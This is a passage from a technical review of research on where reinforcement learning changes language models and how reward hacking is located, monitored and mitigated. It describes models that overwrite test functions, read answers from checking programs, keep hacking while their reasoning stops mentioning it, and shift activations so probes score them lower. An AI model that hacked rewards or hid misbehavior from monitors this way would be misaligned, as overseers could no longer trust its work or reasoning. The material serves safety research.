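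Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured how often a model is undecided. They used *entropy*, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$$

Of more than a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, about half had an entropy below 0.01, roughly that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a 60:40 choice. These high-entropy tokens, which Wang and colleagues call *forking tokens*, were often words that set the direction of the next step, such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", while the most predictable tokens mainly completed words or formulas.

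They then trained models with DAPO using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch and ignoring the rest. The table gives average accuracy and length over six mathematics tests:

| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
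| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Training only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy did no harm to the smallest model and helped the larger ones. Training Qwen3-8B only on the other 80% made it much worse. Wang and colleagues think the high-entropy tokens matter because they keep the policy trying different approaches. But the responses also became longer in every case, and longer reasoning can raise accuracy by itself.

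*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a recent follow-up, has the same problem. Its method measures hesitation by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens and shifts credit toward tokens where the model hesitates. With a 2-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO by 6.55 points on average and did better in all five runs. The model trained this way also wrote answers two to three times as long. Runs with longer answers scored higher, and the experiments can't separate the effect of the credit method from the effect of answer length.

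High entropy also doesn't reliably predict where training changes a model. Wang and colleagues found that entropy changed most at uncertain tokens. In the study by Meng and colleagues, SimpleRL's changes fit that pattern, but DAPO also changed many positions where the original model had been confident.

Training only on forking tokens might slow the discovery of rare exploits, although nobody appears to have tested this. If a policy opens with a compliment once in a thousand answers, the entropy at that position is about 0.008, too low for the opening to count as a forking token. Training would then ignore the opening even in the one answer where the compliment earned extra reward. Updates on later tokens could still reinforce the compliment somewhat, because all positions share the same parameters.

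### Frequent tokens can dominate an update

*DelTA* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) studies the same selection of tokens by analyzing the gradient update. Each token in a batch contributes a gradient vector, the direction in parameter space that would make that token more likely. GRPO-style training in effect averages these vectors separately for responses with positive and negative advantages, then moves the model along the difference between the two averages. A token becomes more likely if its vector aligns better with the positive average than with the negative one, after accounting for the total weight of each side.

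Good and bad solutions share many tokens, including formatting and the names in the problem. Suppose good and bad responses have equal weight and the vectors have only two coordinates, one for formatting and one for a useful step of reasoning. If the averages are $(10, 1)$ for good responses and $(7, -1)$ for bad ones, the update is the difference, $(3, 2)$. It changes formatting more than reasoning, even though formatting is strong in both groups and reasoning is what separates them.

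*DelTA* gives a token more weight if its vector is closer to its own side's average than to the other side's. The weights run only from 0.8 to 1.2, but Qwen3-8B averaged 28.4% on seven mathematics tests with *DelTA*, compared with 24.8% with forking tokens only and 23.0% with DAPO. For Qwen3-14B, the averages were 39.9%, 36.8% and 35.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using these weights only to select tokens. Training on the top half beat training on all tokens, while training on the bottom half soon collapsed. Training on a random half did about as well as training on all tokens, so the top half's advantage did not come simply from using fewer tokens.

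Giving every token in a response the same credit is correct on average, but in a limited batch, a chance difference in a very common pattern can outweigh a real difference in a rare one. *DelTA* probably helps mainly by reducing this noise, though its weights also change the average update.

Like other kinds of finer credit, *DelTA* would also give more weight to a compliment that the evaluator rewards.

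For agents, the useful tokens may be in a different part of the text. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before each action in an environment. Action tokens made up less than 16% of the text, so giving every token equal credit puts most of the update on the reasoning. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, the training signal, by the paper's measure, was concentrated in the action tokens.

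*Not only Where, But when* (2026) lists studies that also found sparse changes, using divergence measurements, changes in token rankings and cross-sampling. However, the size of a shift is a poor measure of a token's importance. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* rescored fixed solutions after telling the model they were correct, and again after telling it they were wrong. Most affected tokens shifted in the same direction both times, and the largest shifts were often on wording that could easily be replaced. These shifts came from added information, not training, but they are a good reason to follow any measurement of divergence with a swap test.

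Meng and colleagues also got an ambiguous result when they used divergence as a training signal. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 45.1% when they gave more credit to tokens whose probabilities had recently changed most, and to 44.9% when they instead gave more credit to tokens whose probabilities had changed least.

### Why the result may not extend to exploits

The main studies of sparse changes used automatic checks to train models, mostly on mathematics, where the surest way to score higher is to solve more problems. The models became better at the intended task. The studies' results don't necessarily apply to exploits or to training with a learned reward model.

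A learned reward model can encourage diffuse exploits, which may change the policy too little at any single token to stand out. Suppose a policy decides after each sentence whether to stop, and training lowers the chance of stopping from 10% to 5%. The average answer doubles from 10 sentences to 20, but the divergence at each decision is only about 0.005. With the 70% cutoff, the divergence would be zero because both models would always continue.

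Small differences can therefore add up. Meng and colleagues prove a limit on the total for a version of cross-sampling that sets its threshold on KL divergence. The KL divergence between the mixed text and the text of the model that supplies the swaps is at most the threshold times the average number of unswapped positions. With a threshold of 0.03 and 1,000 such positions, the limit is 30, which is too loose to guarantee similar behavior. The real total is usually much smaller, but only the accuracy results show that the remaining differences hardly mattered for mathematics.

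### A swap test for reward hacking

Running the same test on a model that hacks could answer the forum question. Researchers would train one policy on tasks with a known loophole until it exploits the loophole regularly, and a second policy on the same tasks with the loophole closed. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained such pairs with RLOO on mathematics and code. It also provides a way to count hacks, by identifying responses that earn the reward while the loophole exists but fail once it is removed.

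The original model would then write responses while the hacking policy chose the tokens at positions with high divergence. The test would measure the share of responses containing hacks instead of the share of correct answers. If a few swaps produced most of the hacking, the original model must have been able to complete a hack once it was started, as the commenter suspected. If hacking appeared only when the threshold was so low that the hacking policy chose nearly every token, the learned change would be spread across many tokens. In the reverse test, the original model would replace a few of the hacking policy's tokens to see whether the hacks stop.

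Swaps from the second policy would serve as a control, because they should improve the work without increasing hacking. With a learned reward model, researchers could measure how much of the reward gain each swap recovers and have independent judges check whether the answers improved.

A positive result would locate the tokens that lead to the hack, which may not be the tokens that produce the score. If one opening word led to a long, heavily formatted answer, the swap test would indicate a localized change even though the reward depends on the whole text.

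No published study seems to have run this test on a reward-hacking model. In the closest experiment, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained gpt-oss-20b on examples of exploits in coding problems that came with flawed checkers and hints about the flaws. The researchers trained a second copy of the model to exploit the problems directly and collected the reasoning it wrote before successful exploits. They then gave the opening words of that reasoning to the first model, at an early stage of its training, and had it finish the response.

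The first model exploited the checker in about 0.03% of attempts without these openings, 4.1% with five words from the second copy, and 18.6% with 100 words. Openings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to encourage the exploit never raised the rate above 0.9%. A few words can make an exploit much more likely, and they work better when they come from a closely related model. But the researchers chose openings that had led to exploits before and transferred whole passages instead of single tokens, so the experiment doesn't show which words mattered.

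Other results from the same experiment are evidence against a simple trigger. The researchers searched the reasoning behind the model's own exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 exploits contained no such word, and many seemed to arise by accident from ordinary reasoning. At a later checkpoint, only 16.7% of 192 exploits contained no such word, and in the rest the first one typically appeared 41% of the way through the reasoning. Deliberate hacking may therefore develop from accidental hacking during training. However, a word search can't rule out a simple trigger, because the trigger might be an ordinary word such as "alternatively".

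EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning, which changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did in the comparison by Meng and colleagues. Hacking could therefore look more diffuse in its models than it would after reinforcement learning. The group had tried reinforcement learning first, but its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that none of the runs the group had the resources to study produced much hacking.

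*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports consistent hacking in a range of open models trained with reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty, the models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. One possible reason is that the penalty applies to every changed token, so a policy incurs less of it by changing only the code and leaving its reasoning alone. A swap test on these models could check this by allowing swaps only in the reasoning or only in the code and comparing how often each produces the hack.

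## Internal activations and weight updates during reward hacking

Researchers can also look for an exploit inside a model, either in its activations (the numbers it computes for each token) or in the changes training made to its weights. An exploit's location can differ between the text, the activations and the weights. For example, padding that fills an entire answer may depend on one simple internal pattern, and a five-word compliment may involve weight changes in every layer.

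### Reading a model's internal state

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token has an *activation*, a list of up to several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. The activation depends only on that token and the tokens before it.

A *linear classifier*, or probe, turns an activation $h$ into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

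Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to activations with known labels. A simpler method, which *HARVE* applied to reward models, subtracts the average activation of examples without a property from the average of examples with it. This gives a *direction* $d$, and $d^\top h$ measures how far a new activation $h$ lies along it. If activations average $(3, 1)$ after flattering openings and $(1, 1)$ after plain ones, the direction is $(2, 0)$. Both methods pick up anything that differs between the two sets of examples. If the flattering answers were also more formal, the direction would partly measure formality.

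A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network, trained without labels, that represents each activation as a combination of a few *features* from a very large set, then rebuilds the activation from them. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats it as a set of linear probes without known labels. Researchers look at the text on which a feature is most active to find out what it represents.

### A hacking score for every token

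In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) estimated reward hacking at each token in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on ordinary instructions and answers and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of everyday tasks with answers that exploit the scoring rule. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the last four layers, then fitted a linear classifier for each layer to tell which version had produced an activation.

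The classifiers give a probability at every token. Averaged over tokens and layers, these probabilities give one score for the response, which counts as a hack if the score is at least 0.5. The researchers tested this monitor on further versions of the models, for which 5% to 90% of the fine-tuning examples were hacks. The table shows when the signal was strongest while the models reasoned, and how well the monitor agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on direct answers (as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 here):

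| Model | Strongest signal | F1, 5% hacks | F1, 50% hacks | F1, 100% hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Late | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Falcon3 7B | Late with 5% or 10% hacks, more even with a larger share | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each model's timing was similar whether it reasoned for 64 or 512 tokens. Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that hacking reflects a broad shift in the policy rather than a single decision near the end. The F1 scores are harder to interpret because they depend on how common hacks are. A monitor that flagged every response would score 0.87 if 77% of them were hacks.

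The models learned to hack by imitating examples, not by discovering what gets rewarded. The main text describes training on example answers, although an appendix names GRPO as the fine-tuning algorithm. As in EleutherAI's experiment, hacking may therefore look more diffuse than it would after reinforcement learning.

The labels are a bigger problem because every activation from the hacking version counted as hacking, even at a word like "the" in a harmless sentence. The classifier could therefore do well by recognizing general differences between the two versions, such as tone or formatting. A late rise in Qwen might mean that the hack comes late, or only that the two versions' styles are easier to tell apart by then. Training both versions on answers in the same style, with and without the exploit, would remove much of this ambiguity.

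Even a perfect classifier of activations wouldn't necessarily locate the exploit in the text. Activations carry information forward, so if a response opens with "What a thoughtful question!" and then gives cooking advice, the classifier might detect flattery at every word of the advice. It might also detect that a compliment is coming before the model writes it. In either case, it would detect flattery at tokens that didn't increase the reward.

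Averaging creates the opposite problem, because the monitor can miss a localized exploit that its token scores detected. If the probability is 0.99 at five tokens of a 256-token response and 0.10 everywhere else, the average is only 0.12.

### Short spikes before a hack

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied 103 long attempts by Qwen3.5-27B at coding tasks with tests altered so that no honest solution could pass. The model hacked in 42 of them. A language-model judge labeled sentence-length segments in which the model planned a hack or explicitly declined to hack. The researchers compared each group of segments with other reasoning from the same attempt, which gave one direction for hacking and another for declining without a comparison between two models.

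The two directions overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Both kinds of segment tend to come when the model is about to stop reasoning and act, so a probe for hacking could partly detect that a decision is near. The researchers subtracted one direction from the other to remove the shared part, but moving away from hacking along the resulting direction also moves the model toward finishing the task.

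Token by token, the position along this combined direction fluctuated most just before the model mentioned or carried out a hack. This suggests that brief spikes predict hacks better than a high average does. Meek and colleagues therefore tried *activation capping*, which changes an activation only if it lies too far in the hacking direction $v$:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t - \max(0,\; v^\top h_t - \tau)\,v$$

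With a threshold $\tau$ of 0, a token at 3 moves back to 0 and a token at −2 stays where it is. Lower thresholds affect more tokens. Each figure below comes from 60 attempts, and the last column shows performance on the original tasks, which have correct tests:

| Change to activations | Hacked the impossible tasks | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 75% |
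| Cap at −4 | 5% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 72% |
| Shift every token by −2 | 3% | 72% |
| Shift every token by −4 | 2% | 70% |

These results are stronger evidence than a signal that can only be read from the activations, because changing the activations changed the behavior. But they don't show that a few tokens caused the hacks, since shifting every token worked about as well as capping, and the lower caps affect many ordinary tokens. A more direct test would cap only the tokens in a spike and, as a control, make equally large changes at other tokens. The direction also isn't specific to coding hacks, since pushing the model toward it during story writing made the characters lie more often.

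### Concept directions during reinforcement learning

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studies hacking that comes from reinforcement learning. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing all the tests, but the policy could also overwrite the function that ran the tests.

In the first 10 steps, both models often replaced the tests with new ones that their own programs then failed. They then went back to honest attempts until about step 25, but seldom solved the problems. After that, they replaced the tests with print statements, which can't fail, and hacking became dominant. Easier problems prevented this return to hacking in Phi-4-mini but not in Llama.

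To track the change in the model's activations, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. In one pair, one sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the other describes fixing the problem. They used 60 pairs per concept to find activation directions for shortcut-taking, deception, and evaluation awareness. All three directions correctly ordered the 20 pairs held back for testing.

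The shortcut score rose with the amount of hacking and stayed flat in runs without the loophole. It also separated hacks from other responses with an AUC of 0.97, so a random hack scored higher than a random other response 97% of the time. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.57, where 0.50 is chance. The deception score rose modestly, and the evaluation awareness score rose in Phi-4-mini but hardly in Llama. Wu and Tang infer that the models represent hacking mainly as taking a shortcut.

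These scores cover whole responses, so they don't locate the hack within the program. The paper says the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but the activation there is the same for every response to that prompt, so it couldn't distinguish between them. The score presumably comes from the last token of the response.

Wu and Tang then used the shortcut score to change the reward. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a response's score exceeds its group's average, the more successful version of their method multiplies the reward of every above-average response by

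$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)$$

Responses at or below the average keep their full reward. A successful hack earns 3.5 points. At $z = 1$, setting $\alpha = 1$ reduces this to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. Setting $\alpha = 2$ reduces it to −1.6. This probably explains why raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 reduced hacking in Phi-4-mini from 84% to 25%, while raising it further made little difference.

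| Method | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: hacks | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Remove the shortcut direction while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiply the reward, $\alpha = 2$ | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Train without the loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

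The method separates hacks from honest solutions only crudely. Since $\sigma(z)$ is at least 0.5 for any response with an above-average shortcut score, $\alpha = 2$ removes the entire reward from every such response, including honest solutions. If every response in a group is a hack, those with below-average scores keep their full reward, which may be one reason some hacking remained.

Internal signals can also appear before the hacking does. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming tasks with incomplete tests. At each checkpoint they asked it about the same set of finished programs and recorded its activations before it answered. They looked for directions that tracked its ability to judge whether a program was correct, predict whether the tests would accept it, and explain how to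 exploit the difference. The three signals emerged at about steps 22, 43 and 96, while sustained hacking began at about step 164. However, they built the directions from activations at step 200, so the directions could not have served as a warning during the same run.

Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy without an evaluator (61% before, 59% after). However, ordinary failures became more common, and fewer programs passed the incomplete tests by solving part of the task. The researchers therefore see the result as evidence that the directions affect how the model responds to an evaluator, rather than as a clean mitigation.

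Probes may also become less reliable once training penalizes what they detect. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during ordinary training; the directions before and after had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. But activations can still move relative to a fixed direction. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, policies trained with a probe penalty first learned hacks that the probe already missed. Later, their activations shifted so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. The shift was largest at the monitored layer and its neighbor, but this doesn't show how it was distributed across the text.

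### Features of a reconstructed reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, studied a separate network instead of the policy's own activations. They reconstructed the reward that could explain how RLHF had changed a model. For each prompt, they took one response from the trained model and four from the original, and trained a network $R$ to pick out the trained model's response:

$$P(\text{response } i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

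The network learns to give high scores to responses that became more likely during training. This resembles DPO's implicit reward, except that a separate network produces the score, which applies to the whole response. In tests with known reward models, the reconstructed and real rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89.

A sparse autoencoder then splits the score into contributions from features. To find the features behind a known hack, the researchers flag each feature whose average contribution on hacked responses is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For example, a feature for repeating the question might normally add 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and add 0.5 on hacks. It would be flagged because 0.5 is three standard deviations above its usual level. A feature for useful advice that normally adds 1.0, with a standard deviation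 of 0.4, and adds 1.1 on hacks would not be flagged, even though it contributes more to the score.

For a policy that wrote overly long answers, this method flagged 22 features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For a policy that refused too many harmless requests, it flagged 19 features. The flagged features' total contribution separated hacks from other responses with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.86, respectively, compared with 0.79 and 0.63 for simple rules made for each problem.

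Padding can therefore be spread throughout the text but fairly concentrated among the features that explain the reward. Like the directions in *HARVE*, these features describe a whole response, so they don't show which tokens carry the exploit or how the policy produces it. The small number of features also depends on the cutoff, and finding them requires roughly 100 to 500 known hacks.

The features were nevertheless useful for repairing the model. In a test of over-optimization with a known true reward, the training reward exceeded the true reward by 1.86 points after ordinary PPO. Further training without the flagged features reduced this gap to 0.62, and penalizing those features reduced it to 0.41. A stronger KL penalty left a gap of 1.42. In the refusal experiment, penalizing the features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model still refused about as many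 harmful ones.

### The direction of weight updates

Activations change from token to token, but the weights are the same for the whole response. Let $\Delta W$ be the change training has made to one of the model's weight matrices. A *singular value decomposition* writes it as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

When the weight matrix receives an activation $h$, the largest singular component of its update adds $\sigma_1 (v_1^\top h)\,u_1$ to the output. The vector $v_1$ determines which activations trigger the change, and $u_1$ determines what it adds. If $v_1^\top h$ is large only at the first token of an answer, the component changes the model's behavior there. If $v_1^\top h$ is slightly above zero at every token, the component changes the behavior a little at each one. A weight update concentrated in one component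 can therefore produce either a localized or a diffuse exploit.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt and compared $u_1$ at steps 20 and 80. In a clean run, the average similarity between the two directions was around 0.8 for nearly all types of weight matrix. In a hacking run, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some individual layers the similarity fell below 0.1.

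The researchers interpret this rotation as a departure from the model's natural learning path. A simpler possibility is that learning any new behavior rotates the updates. Ordinary training reached a high rate of hacking within about 50 steps, so the policy learned a new behavior between the two measurements. Learning a legitimate skill in that period might rotate the updates just as much, and a clean run in which the policy learns one would be a useful control.

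To prevent the rotation, Deng and colleagues first train briefly on clean solutions and record the main output directions of the resulting weight changes. During reinforcement learning, they project each gradient $G$ onto this trusted subspace:

$$G' = U \Lambda U^\top G$$

The columns of $U$ are the trusted directions, and $\Lambda$ gives more weight to those that mattered most in the clean training. With only one trusted direction, updates to a matrix can change its output only along that direction. They can still change which activations trigger that output, so the projection doesn't rule out every hack.

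The table shows the true reward, measured with the loophole closed:

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
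| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization are general methods for stabilizing training. Projection beat both after one and two passes, and its high peak scores suggest that it didn't just slow all learning. Projection also had the advantage of clean example solutions, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't use.

Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it covers one small model and one loophole. The projection delayed hacking more clearly than it prevented it. With one direction, the policy had not reached the high hacking rate by step 400, but with 5 or 10 directions it reached that rate at about step 200. At the paper's batch settings, two passes through the data take about 190 steps, so the last column of the table stops just before step 200.

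## Experiments that target training signals or penalties at chosen tokens

Projecting updates onto trusted directions limits what training can change anywhere in a response. A developer who knows where a behavior appears may want a narrower correction, such as penalizing compliments in the final answer without changing the rest of the response. The correction may still spread to other tokens, because all tokens share the same parameters and reinforcement learning gives early tokens credit for whatever follows them.

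### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this reasoning for misbehavior, often with a second model as a monitor. In 2025, OpenAI showed that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning may continue to misbehave while its reasoning stops revealing it. OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that check the final answer. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that a penalty on the answer alone can have the same result, which they call *feedback spillover*.

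Write $c$ for the reasoning, $o$ for the final answer, and $P(o)$ for a penalty that depends only on the answer. The log-probability of the response is the sum of one part for the reasoning and one for the answer, so the penalty adds two terms to the policy gradient:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[P(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[P(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)\big]$$

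The first term makes reasoning less likely if it tends to lead to penalized answers. Drori and colleagues call this *conditional* spillover. It is ordinary credit assignment, and the term averages to zero only if the reasoning has no influence on the penalty. The second term trains the answer. Because the same parameters $\theta$ also produce the reasoning, making a phrase rarer in the answer can make it rarer in the reasoning too. This is *parametric* spillover.

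The first term can be the larger one. Suppose that half the time, the reasoning about the egg question includes a plan to compliment the user. The answer contains a compliment 90% of the time with the plan and 10% of the time without it, and each compliment incurs a 1-point penalty. The average update lowers the logit for the plan by 0.20, but it lowers the logit for the compliment by only 0.045, with or without the plan.

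In this example the spillover is harmless because fewer plans lead to fewer compliments. It becomes harmful when the task reward depends on a behavior and the penalty depends on mentioning it. Reasoning that mentions the behavior makes an answer that mentions it more likely, so the first term suppresses the mention in the reasoning while the task reward continues to reinforce the behavior.

Each of the two remedies that Drori and colleagues tested removes one term's effect on the reasoning. *Mind & face* uses separate models for the reasoning and the answer, so that training the answer can't change the parameters behind the reasoning. *Reward targeting* drops the first term. With both remedies, a task reward $R$, and separate parameters $\phi$ for the reasoning and $\psi$ for the answer, the updates are

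$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(c \mid x)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[(R - P)\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(o \mid x, c)\big]$$

The reasoning model now learns only from the task reward, so the updates no longer follow the gradient of the total reward. If some lines of reasoning would help the answer avoid the penalty honestly, training does not reward the reasoning model for finding them.

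### Results in three environments

Drori and colleagues trained models with the task reward alone, with the penalty added, and with the penalty plus one or both remedies. They averaged each result over 10 runs and never penalized the reasoning directly.

| Task and model | What the penalty targeted in the answer | Effect of the penalty on the reasoning | Training reward with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
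| Puzzles in a computer terminal, Qwen3-8B | Mentions of the checking program, or of reading it | Fewer mentions of reading the solution from it | Still high |
| Factoring a derivative, Qwen-14B | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative vanished | Same as with the penalty alone |
| Questions with hints, Qwen3-4B | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions | Close to zero |

In the terminal task, the researchers randomized the correct answer, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading that answer from the program that checked its work. The model kept doing this after training with the penalty. The two remedies together eliminated the spillover.

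In the factoring task, the model could avoid writing the expanded derivative by using the product rule, and the prompt included examples of how to do this. Both remedies together restored most of the expanded derivatives in the reasoning. The penalty had removed the text it targeted, which shows that penalizing the answer can change how a model reasons, but the researchers acknowledge that this isn't a case of hidden misbehavior.

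In the hint task, the difficult one, the correct answer was random and the prompt revealed it in a hint, so the model had to use the hint to earn the task reward. Each remedy alone preserved mentions of the hint in the reasoning but lowered the training reward. With both, the reasoning mentioned the hint about as often as it did without any penalty, but the reward was close to zero. Because the reward is the task score plus the penalty, it doesn't show by itself whether the answers were wrong or were correct but penalized. Either way, the result doesn't fit the paper's abstract, which describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement, meaning that neither readable reasoning nor task performance got worse.

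### Objections to the spillover experiments

Some of the main objections responded to an earlier version of the work, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen3-4B on a terminal task with no honest solution. Penalizing the phrase "ground truth" in the answer nearly eliminated it from the reasoning without lowering task performance. Using separate models brought the phrase back in only 5 of 10 runs, as expected if separation blocks just one of the two routes.

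The safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned how worrying the results were and pointed out that the exploit needed little or no reasoning, that the penalty was designed to cause the effect, and that the model could earn the reward only by cheating. When a language-model judge supplied the penalty, its score for how much the reasoning discussed reading the checking program fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, and the share of tasks passed fell by 11 percentage points. This could be evidence that hiding the behavior hurts performance, or that the penalty partly worked.

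Luke Marks, a co-author, accepted the caveats but replied that these runs were short. In a run four times as long, the judge's measure fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs. This is a single run, but it suggests that the drop in performance may be temporary.

Tomek Korbak, another safety researcher, suggested that one-word penalties could spill over because training lowers the output layer's weights for that word. A penalty meant for the answer would then make the word rarer throughout the response, regardless of context. This can't explain the results from experiments where a judge penalized a topic instead of a word. Korbak also expected spillover to shrink in larger models with more reasoning training. The follow-up by Drori and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

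The researchers also limit their claim because the model in these experiments could leave out the penalized text and still succeed, and earlier work found that models don't hide reasoning they need to complete a task.

### Training pressure on the reasoning itself

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that acted directly on the model's reasoning, with its written thoughts visible to the training signal. The run was not part of any production model. The passage is quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

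During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure greatly overstates the fall in openly discussed hacks. If the 26% rise in hack-like features means 26% more hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80, and unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the number of hacks went up.

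In a comparable run that hid the thoughts from the training signal, hack-related mentions stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. If training in that run penalized signs of hacking in the answer, the result also suggests that spillover from answers to thoughts can be small.

### Penalizing or discarding whole responses

Penalties may not need to target particular tokens. Over many responses, the updates at tokens unrelated to the score cancel, so a penalty on a whole response should still act mainly on the tokens responsible for a hack. A 2025 benchmark tested two response-level measures on Qwen3-4B, which was trained with GRPO to solve programming problems but could overwrite the function that tested its programs. Without either measure, the trained model hacked about 79% of the time. One measure subtracted a penalty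 from the reward of each response that a monitor flagged as a hack. The other, *screening*, discarded flagged responses before the update.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty held the hacking rate near zero and screening held it at 0.9%. The models trained with these methods also both solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

The small amount of hacking under screening shows how a correction can miss related behavior. Some responses contained a correct program and also overwrote the test function. The monitor didn't flag them because the program was correct. They became more common during training, and hacks then slowly increased too, probably because the same tokens overwrite the test function in both kinds of response. GRPO reinforces those tokens along with everything else in a correct solution. Screening discards the hacks, which would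 have counted against those tokens, while the penalty keeps the hacks and gives them a lower reward.

To simulate the mistakes real monitors make, the researchers flipped some of the perfect monitor's labels. At equal monitor accuracy, the penalty prevented hacking more reliably, but coding performance was 2.3 percentage points higher on average with screening. Across all accuracy levels, hacking exceeded 20% in four runs with screening and one with the penalty.

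The rewards in the benchmark show how large a penalty must be. A response earned 0.5 points for correct formatting and 3 more for passing the tests, and the penalty was 3. With a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns on average

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

This is more than the 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer, so training still favors hacking when correct solutions are rare. Hacking took over in one of three runs with this monitor. A penalty above 3.33 (the extra reward from hacking divided by the detection rate) would have brought the average below 0.5. But if the monitor also flags 10% of honest solutions, a penalty that size costs each correct solution a third of a point on average.

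Screening doesn't allow this adjustment. Hacks that the monitor misses keep their full reward, and those it catches have no effect on the policy, so better detection slows the learning of hacks but doesn't reverse it. Heavy screening also shrinks the batch, which gives each missed hack more influence on the update.

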